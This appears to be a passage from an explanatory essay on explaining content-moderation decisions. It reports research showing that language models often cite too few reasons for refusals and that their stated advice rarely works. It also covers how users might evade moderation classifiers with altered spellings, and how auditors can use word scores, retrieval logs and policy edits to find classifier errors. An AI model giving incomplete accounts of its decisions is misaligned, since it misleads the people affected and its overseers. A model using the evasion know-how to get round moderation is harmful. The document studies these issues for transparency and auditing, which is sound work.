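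A user can fix the one problem that a removal notice cites and still lose the post under another rule. The family in Arunkumar's housing example faced the same kind of problem. Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations to measure how often language models leave people in this position. In six of the seven rule systems, when a decision had several reasons, citing one correct reason almost never made a reversal possible. In the seventh, all the reasons involved the person's role, so a single change could fix them together. Both situations can arise in moderation. If the same phrase breaks a ban on vermin comparisons and a broader ban on dehumanizing language, removing it fixes both violations. But if a post calls immigrants vermin and also gives a neighbour's phone number, the user has to remove both.

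When a refusal has several reasons, checking that the cited reason is correct does not show whether acting on the explanation could help. Correctness predicted this well for refusals with one reason, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the smaller open models, but no better than chance for refusals with several (0.49). Three language models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness.

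The judges did better when Arunkumar asked them whether changing the cited facts would reverse the refusal. GPT-6 Luna had an AUROC of 0.97, but a weaker judge reached only 0.67. Before sending a notice, a platform can test this more directly by making the edits the notice implies and rerunning the moderation system.

More capable models usually cited enough of the reasons for a refusal to make a reversal possible, but they did so less often as the number of reasons grew. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the leading commercial models cited enough of them in an average of 84% of cases. Asking models to list every rule that caused the refusal raised this rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve. Asking three smaller models what the person should change hardly helped.

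These rates are also optimistic because an explanation counts as successful if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the model never suggested. Arunkumar also had 13 models write directly to the person and tested their advice exactly as written. The advice worked in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

None of the seven systems was a moderation policy, and Arunkumar counted only changes that left the original request intact. The writer of the running post could make such a change by replacing "vermin" with "names", which keeps the criticism, but someone whose whole purpose was to call immigrants vermin could not. The running post was also permitted from the start, so its writer should not have to change it. A notice that mentions only "vermin" could lead the writer to reword a permitted post instead of appealing.

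### Do explanations teach evasion?

Platforms sometimes object that detailed explanations help people avoid detection. If a notice reveals that a post would have stayed up without "vermin", a hostile user could try "v3rmin". Arunkumar acknowledges that listing every reason for refusing computer access can help an attacker probe the rules. But Arunkumar thinks applicants for public benefits should learn every reason they were refused, or at least that there are several, because incomplete explanations waste their time and money.

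The Reddit studies do not settle the question, because fewer removals could mean that users follow the rules or that they have learned to hide violations. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem about earlier research, but their own measure has it too. A user who keeps posting insults in a spelling that moderators miss would count as compliant. The UF Warrington College of Business reports a rise in upvotes, which is some evidence of real improvement, but communities can upvote content that breaks the rules.

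The risk of evasion depends on what the platform reveals. Citing a published rule gives an evader little new information, while exact word scores and thresholds show how small a change would be enough to avoid removal. Platforms could therefore tell users every rule they broke, show them the relevant part of the post, and keep the scores for moderators and auditors. Users could still evade moderation by trying different spellings and seeing which posts stay up.

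### Auditors

Auditors need explanations that they can combine across many decisions. For an embedding classifier, they can average word scores over thousands of removals and look for high-scoring words that should not affect the decision. Kennedy and colleagues found this way that their classifier relied on group names. Dhara and Sheth also see word scores mainly as a tool for diagnosing failures, not for improving accuracy. Averages are less useful for finding a missed exception because they hide how words combine.

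For a retrieval-augmented moderator, the log of retrieved entries is a better place to look for missing exceptions. If a system removed 10,000 posts under the vermin rule but retrieved the condemnation exception for only 3,000 of them, the auditor can search the other 7,000 for posts like the running example. This search takes little effort, but it misses cases in which the model received the exception and misapplied it.

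Quotations from the policy can help find those cases. Majumdar and colleagues required the model to quote the policy for permitted posts as well as for violations. A program can check that every quotation appears in the policy and count how often the model cites each exception. Since the model selected the quotations after its verdict, an auditor should use these counts only to select cases for testing.

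Free-text rationales are harder to combine and may contain little information. In its audit of reclaimed slurs, *Policy Over Purpose* found that when a prompt supplies definitions and labels, a model can write a fluent justification that only states whether the text meets the criteria. Without that guidance, models pointed to features of the text, such as emoji, hashtags and colloquial language. Even a large set of rationales that repeat the policy's definition would give an auditor few clues about which posts the model had misread.

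Once an auditor suspects an error, changing the input and rerunning many cases is more informative than reading more explanations. *Policy Over Purpose* did this with ShieldGemma by adding to its policy a sentence stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, as intended, but also by 0.06 for slurs used as insults. A platform would need to know about this side effect before adopting the new wording.
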